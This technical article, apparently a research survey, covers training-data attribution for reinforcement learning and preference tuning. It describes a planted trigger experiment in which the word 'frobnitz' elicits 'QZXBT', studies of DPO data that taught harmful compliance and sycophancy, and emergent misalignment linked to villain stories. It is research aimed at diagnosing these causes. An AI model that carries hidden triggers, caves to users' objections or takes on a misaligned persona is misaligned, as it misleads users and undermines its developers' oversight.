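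How later data is treated affects the explanation of ChatGPT's goblin metaphors, which OpenAI traced to a reward and to later training on model-written text. Suppose someone removes the original reward but keeps the later training sets unchanged. Those sets still contain the goblin text, so much of the habit might survive, and the text would appear to be its main cause. If the later training sets are allowed to change as a result of removing the reward, much of that text might never exist, and the text's effects would also be attributed to the reward. Both answers could be correct, but only the second estimates what would have happened without the reward.

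A claim that a rating caused flattery also needs to specify which version of the model it is about. The rating could make the model more flattering by the end of the week but have no effect on the version released a month later, if further training corrected the flattery in between.

### When replay is the right question

Replay is the right choice if the later data will stay the same. Suppose a user asks a company to delete a conversation, and the company plans to retrain its model on the rest of its stored data. Replay then predicts the result of the deletion, even if the model originally gathered that data itself. Re-collection would instead estimate what would have happened if the model had never learned from that conversation.

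The data filter that Liu and colleagues built is a less obvious case. It trains a policy for several rounds, removes the records that seem to have done the most harm, and retrains from the starting parameters on the remaining stored records. They leave out the sampling effect because this saves computation and seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. A better reason is that the second pass gathers no new data, so the improved policy starts to affect the data the learner encounters only after that pass.

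Replay also suits questions about how a particular run reached its final parameters, given the data it received. An engineer may want to know whether a faulty record from the first day still affected the parameters a week later, or whether later updates had erased its direct effect. If the data were allowed to change, the result would also include the record's effect on what the learner did next. Bottou and colleagues defend such questions even when the imagined change could not happen in practice. For example, one can ask how an advertising system would have performed with a different model "without incurring user or advertiser reactions", although any real change would provoke some. They recommend stating the assumption that there are no such reactions and monitoring signs that it is failing, such as human ratings of how relevant the advertisements are.

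Replay becomes harder to interpret as the alteration gets larger, because the altered learner trains on data that suited a different learner. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives an extreme example. It describes pairs of networks with the same architecture, trained on the same stream of Atari experience, in which only one network chose the actions. The passive network generally failed to learn adequately from data that were good enough for the active one. After 100 million steps, the two preferred different actions in more than 75% of situations on average. The passive network probably failed because it could overrate an action and never see the result, whereas an active learner would try the action and discover the mistake. If removing many records makes a replayed model much worse, part of the decline may come from learning from another model's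 choices.

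## Experiments that test attribution in reinforcement learning

In each round of PPO, the learner gathers a batch of experience and trains on it several times before acting again, so the data stays fixed while the learner updates. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) used this in *A Snapshot of Influence* to trace each round's update to the records in its batch.

### Scores for one round of training

Hu and colleagues score a record much as TracIn does, by multiplying the gradient of the record's training objective by the gradient of a target. One target is the log-probability of a chosen action in a chosen situation. The other is a proxy for the return, which rises when actions with positive estimated advantages become more likely and actions with negative ones become less likely.

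This second target uses the same batch and advantage estimates as the update itself. At the start of the round, its gradient is the batch's average policy gradient, so a record scores below zero if its own gradient opposes that average. In the grid game FrozenLake, the researchers ran many extra episodes to get better advantage estimates. These showed that the lowest-scoring records' original estimates often had the wrong sign, such as a large positive advantage for a bad move.

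The researchers tested the scores by removing the records with negative scores from a round and retraining from that round's starting parameters. The resulting policies consistently earned more reward than the originals. This retraining is a real counterfactual for one round, but it tests the removed records as a group rather than any individual score.

Filtering every round in this way let the learner match ordinary PPO in 20–67% fewer rounds. Removing a similar share of records at random made learning worse, so the gain did not come simply from having less data. The published gains use the best of several discard fractions, so they are somewhat larger than a user should expect. The researchers also used the filter when training GPT-Neo, a 2.7-billion-parameter language model, to write less toxic text. It dropped about half the records and cut the total running time to roughly a quarter.

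Hu and colleagues also tracked the scores over the course of training in a driving simulator, to see which records most strengthened the habit of slowing down behind another car. Early in training, these were records in which slowing down had a positive advantage or another action had a negative one, whatever the situation. Later, they came mostly from situations that resembled following a car. Near the end, most scores were close to zero and mainly noise. They acknowledge that their framework has no clear counterfactual interpretation, mainly because it leaves out a record's effect on later data.

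### Following a record into later rounds

Liu and colleagues tested their extension to later rounds on two simulated robots. They removed random groups of 4,096 records, retrained 32 times per group with newly gathered data, and compared the results with the predictions. The rank correlation was 0.19 on one robot and 0.22 on the other, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for TracIn. These correlations are much lower than the 0.96 that MAGIC reached on a fixed training set, but MAGIC had the advantage of a fixed random seed.

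The FrozenLake experiment removed single uses of a record and let the later data change as a result. The correlation was 0.69 for the full method, 0.46 for the method without the sampling effect, and 0.54 for TracIn. The last two figures have standard errors of about 0.16, so the apparent benefit of including the sampling effect could be due to chance.

Liu and colleagues' data filter, which leaves that effect out, needed about 43% fewer rollouts than ordinary PPO to reach the same performance, averaged over six tasks. Scoring the records and training a second time added 62–128% to the computing time of each round, and the filter took longer overall than PPO on two of the six tasks. In a toxicity experiment like the earlier one, the filter was more than twice as fast as the method of Hu and colleagues, but Liu and colleagues set the discard ratio to 10% for both methods, whereas Hu and colleagues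 had dropped about half the records in their own test.

### A planted behaviour

A filter can improve learning even if many of its scores are wrong, and in these tasks nobody knows which records taught the policy its behaviour. Nautiyal therefore planted a behaviour with a known cause in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. The planted behaviour was to respond to prompts containing the invented word "frobnitz" with another invented word, "QZXBT".

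A short supervised warm-up on ten examples gave the model an initial tendency to write QZXBT. The model then trained with GRPO for 1,000 steps, writing 16 replies per step. During the first 200 steps, a random half of the replies could receive a bonus of 8 if they contained QZXBT. An attribution method should find the replies that received the bonus. In three runs that differed only in the random seed, the trained model produced QZXBT on 100%, 40% and 70% of 20 test prompts.

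Nautiyal confirmed the cause by retraining in an earlier, closely matched setup, where the bonus applied throughout training. Leaving out the boosted replies lowered the rate by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs, while leaving out the same number of other replies, chosen at random, never changed it.

With 20 test prompts, a drop of 15 points is only three answers. In the first run the rate was already about 100%, so random removal could have weakened the habit without lowering the score. Removing the boosted replies still left the rate in that run at about 65%, which Nautiyal attributes to the warm-up. Even so, removing the boosted replies made a difference in every run, while removing random ones did not in any, which is good evidence that the bonus was a cause of the habit.

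The attribution methods were much less successful. Nautiyal first gave every reply in a training step the same score, based on that step's gradient, and checked how many of the top-ranked replies had been boosted. A second test scored replies one at a time, and a third used only the gradient from the QZXBT tokens.

| Test | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole steps, ranked by similarity to the QZXBT direction: share boosted | 40.4% | 38.3% | 42.1% |
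| Whole steps, ranked by gradient size alone: share boosted | 42.2% | 39.6% | 38.5% |
| Random ranking: share boosted | 8.7% | 10.0% | 8.1% |
| Single replies, by similarity (0.5 is guessing) | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Single replies, by gradient size (0.5 is guessing) | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| QZXBT tokens only, cosine similarity | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.30 |

Similarity to the QZXBT direction scored well, but gradient size, which uses no information about QZXBT, did better than every targeted method in two of the three runs. Under GRPO, groups with equal rewards contribute no gradient, and the bonus made rewards unequal, so large gradients mark the steps where the bonus was active. Among early steps with a nonzero gradient, every method was within about three percentage points of chance. Even a perfect method could have beaten chance by only about 11 points there, because all 16 replies in a step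 had the same score.

In the second test, a saved version of each model wrote new replies, and each method was scored on whether it ranked those with QZXBT above the others in their group. By then 82–93% of replies contained the word, so a reply without it was unusual for the model. The average probability the model gave to a reply's words therefore identified the QZXBT replies at least as well as any gradient method did. After correcting for this, as the figures in the table do, gradient size worked in the first run, similarity in the second and both in the third. On a fresh set of replies from the second model, the similarity score fell from 0.62 to 0.53, which is close to guessing.

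The model had not been trained on any of these new replies. The test therefore measures whether a gradient reveals that a reply contains the behaviour, not whether the reply caused the behaviour.

The QZXBT tokens gave a positive signal in all three runs when the target came from places where the model had written the word itself. When the target was made by putting QZXBT at the start of a reply, the similarities were close to zero or negative. Nautiyal suggests scoring the words that carry a behaviour instead of whole replies, which seems sensible because a few words can have little effect on the gradient of a long reply. But gradients for the same word in similar contexts should resemble one another whether or not any of the replies received a bonus, so the positive signal is not yet evidence that token-level scores identify causes.

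The experiment covers one small model, one training algorithm and one trigger, and the behaviour needed a supervised warm-up. The trigger also makes the task unusually easy, because a text search for QZXBT among highly rewarded replies would find nearly all the boosted ones, whereas flattery leaves no such marker to search for.

### Removing an experience or only its penalty

If a learner is simple enough, researchers can calculate the effect of a record exactly. In *D'BEAST*, Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026) trained an agent in the driving simulator CARLA using a table with one value for each action in each coarsely described situation. They logged every update and its step size, so they could edit the log, replay it from the same starting table and calculate the exact effect of the edit.

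They edited "bad experiences", their term for updates that involved an event such as a collision, leaving the road or touching the edge of a lane. One edit omitted these updates, and the other kept them but removed the penalty for the event. The table shows how many of 40 test drives reached the goal, for the three training stages where an edit made a significant difference.

| Stage | Original log | Without bad experiences | Without their penalties |
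|---|---|---|---|
| Loop with four right turns | 40 | 27 | 9 |
| Pedestrian crossing | 34 | 32 | 10 |
| Full task | 33 | 0 | 0 |

In two stages, removing only the penalties did more damage than removing the whole experiences. Without its penalty, a manoeuvre that takes the car to the edge of the road still earns reward for progress along the route, so the agent can learn to prefer it. If the whole experience is removed, the agent only learns less about that manoeuvre.

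The method can also explain single decisions. In one situation the agent steered left and braked instead of driving straight on, a choice it preferred by 6.14 points of expected return. Removing a single update from training episode 435, in which driving straight had taken the car off the road, made the agent prefer driving straight by 1.49 points. Removing only the penalty from that update left a preference of 0.48 for steering left. The penalty therefore accounts for 5.66 of the total change of 7.63, and the rest of the experience for 1.97. Such shares often depend on which part is removed first, but here only one order is possible, because the penalty cannot remain once its update is removed.

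Irfan and colleagues examined 47 decisions made shortly before one of the edited agents failed. In 46 of them, editing a small group of bad experiences, with a median size of one, made the original agent choose the failing agent's action. Editing the same number of bad experiences chosen at random from elsewhere never changed the decision, but this is a weak control because updates to distant entries in a table rarely affect a given entry. A better control removed ordinary updates for the rival action in the same situation. That changed 6 of the 26 decisions where such updates existed, so bad experiences were not always the only cause. Many decisions in the full task were near ties, which a small edit can reverse.

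The drop from 33 successes to none needs another control, because bad experiences made up 22% of the updates in that part of training and the researchers did not try removing an equal number of ordinary ones. The result is also a replay effect. An agent that had not learned from leaving the road would have left it more often and had more chances to learn.

### From single decisions to habits

People usually want to explain a pattern, and a pattern may consist of decisions that are each unremarkable. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, give the example of a music recommender that answers 10% of requests with the same song. Each choice might be defensible, but the frequency is a fault. They define a behaviour measure as any function that takes a policy and returns a number,

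$$m: \Pi \to \mathbb{R}$$

where $\Pi$ is the set of possible policies. For the recommender, $m$ could be the average probability of that song over a fixed list of requests. Because this average depends smoothly on the policy's parameters, it could replace the target in the method of Hu and colleagues, and each training record would then get a score for its effect on the whole habit.

Rachum and colleagues propose this but do not implement it. A fixed list keeps computation low and avoids sampling noise, but it misses changes in how often a learner encounters each situation. If a record leads a robot to enter crowded aisles more often, the robot will have more near-collisions even if its behaviour in each aisle stays the same, and a measure over a fixed list of aisles would not change.

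### Unwanted traits in preference data

Much of the evidence about real habits in language models comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of replies to make the chosen reply more likely relative to the rejected one. The pairs exist before training starts, so researchers can edit them and retrain without having to work out how the edit would have changed data collected later.

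Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, by Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri (2026), studies how OLMo 2 7B, an open model, began during DPO to comply with harmful requests that included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. The researchers recorded the model's internal activity on compliant and refusing replies and took the average difference as the direction of the new behaviour. They then ranked all 378,000 training pairs by how closely the difference between the chosen and rejected replies matched this direction.

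Removing the top 30,000 pairs and retraining reduced the behaviour by 63%, more than removing the same number of pairs chosen by gradients or by a language-model judge. Ranking the pairs this way cost about $30 in computing time, compared with $320 for gradients and $500 for the judge. Many of the top pairs had a compliant reply marked as chosen and a refusal as rejected. Swapping the two labels reduced the behaviour by 78%. Because swapping also teaches the model to refuse, the larger figure does not mean that these pairs caused more of the fault than the removal had shown.

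The same method failed on sycophancy. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked models factual questions, objected to their correct answers and counted how often they switched to wrong ones. In OLMo 3 7B, the rate rose from 12% before DPO to 32% after. Yet only 11 of about 260,000 pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and none of those showed the model giving in. Chosen replies also endorsed the user's view slightly less often (5.9%) than rejected ones (6.4%), so the data did not favour agreement in general.

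The cause seems to be which model wrote the replies. In nearly half the data, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every chosen reply and a very small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected reply. The large model gives in to objections 22.5 times as often as the small one. Training on these pairs alone produced a rate of 35%. Reversing the labels, so that the small model's replies became the chosen ones, lowered the rate to 0.6%, well below its starting value.

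This reversal used the same prompts and replies, so it is strong evidence that the contrast between the two models caused the change, but it does not show which part of that contrast mattered. Across 15 students trained on different pairs of teacher models, the ratio of the two teachers' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates. But larger models were often more sycophantic, so a difference in general ability could explain part of the relationship.

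Removing up to 60,000 pairs chosen by Goodfire's method did not reduce the sycophancy. We can conclude little about the method from this alone, because about 75,000 random pairs from the two-teacher data were enough to produce the full effect, and far more than that remained. Similarly, removing one of two copies of an example may have no effect because the other remains. In a more direct test, one model was trained on the 25,000 pairs that another method ranked as most sycophantic, and a second on 25,000 random pairs. With the usual training settings, the two were equally sycophantic. Blank and colleagues conclude that the signal is spread thinly through the data, and both results support this.

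### Misalignment traced to stories about villains

Researchers have also tried to trace emergent misalignment beyond the fine-tuning data to text from pretraining. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. The models then gave misaligned answers to 17–35% of unrelated questions. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. One feature in Gemma 3 27B normally responds to requests for an "evil" or uncensored assistant. Strengthening it in a well-behaved copy made 62% of the answers misaligned, so the feature can cause the behaviour.

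They then searched a million web documents for those that most activated such features, and found many stories about villains, manipulation and domination. To test whether this text could cause misalignment, they fine-tuned models on it in several forms. Models trained on lightly edited human documents never gave more than 4.6% misaligned answers, and the settings with the highest rates also made many answers incoherent. Gemma 3 gave 10.4% misaligned answers after training on new questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote with the documents as inspiration, compared with 4.0% under the same settings when the inspiration was random documents.

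The villain stories therefore had some effect, but so did the question-and-answer form or the model-written style. All these experiments add text to a finished model. To show that such stories created the feature, researchers would have to remove them from the pretraining data and train the model again. Vetter and colleagues describe this part of their attribution as correlational. Their million documents are also a stand-in for the models' real pretraining data, which is not public.

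### A habit in a deployed model

OpenAI's account of why ChatGPT often mentioned goblins is a rare case of a developer tracing a released model's habit to a particular reward. The investigation began with user complaints about the model's tone. Staff checked for verbal tics and found that the use of "goblin" had risen by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. They then used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare replies that contained creature words with replies to the same training tasks that did not. This comparison pointed to the reward for the Nerdy personality.

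OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned creatures less often. The released model's parameters had not changed, so this drop is evidence about the effect of the Nerdy prompt, not of training. GPT-5.5, which began training before OpenAI found the cause, is more informative about training. It never launched with the Nerdy personality but mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, so the habit evidently no longer depended on the prompt. However, GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data also contained many examples with these words, so we cannot tell from its behaviour how much of the habit came directly from the reward and how much from the examples.

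OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, so if the goblins disappear from later models, that will not separate the two causes either.

### What a convincing test needs

OpenAI could separate the effect of the reward from the effect of creature words in the fine-tuning data by training four versions of a model, one for each combination of the two being present or absent. To measure the reward's full effect, and not only a replay effect, it would also have to regenerate the fine-tuning replies with models that had never received the reward.

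One run of each version would not be enough. The rates in Nautiyal's three runs were 100%, 40% and 70%, a standard deviation of 30 points. With that much variation, a comparison of unrelated runs would need 32 with the suspected cause and 32 without it for a difference of 15 points to be twice its standard error. Using the same seeds in both groups can reduce the number of runs needed if the paired runs stay similar enough.

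A good control removes as much data as the attribution method does, but chooses it by a rule that takes less computation. Random choice is the minimum. Nautiyal's results show that experiments also need controls that choose by gradient size and by the probability of the reply, and by text search when the behaviour has an obvious marker. If the behaviour survives removal, training on the suspected data alone also helps, because the remaining data may have been enough to produce the behaviour by itself.

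Finally, the experiment should test a behaviour that the researchers did not deliberately train in. The Alignment Forum post *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* tests many attribution methods on OLMo 3's supervised fine-tuning data. When the researchers mixed in data that cause emergent misalignment, a language-model judge was best at finding the added data, followed by a probe. For most of the model's ordinary habits, removing the documents that a method ranked highest worked no better than removing documents at random. For example, removing the top-ranked 10% did not make the model say "Your feelings are valid" less often, even though fewer than 0.2% of the documents contained both "valid" and a word like "feeling" or "concern".
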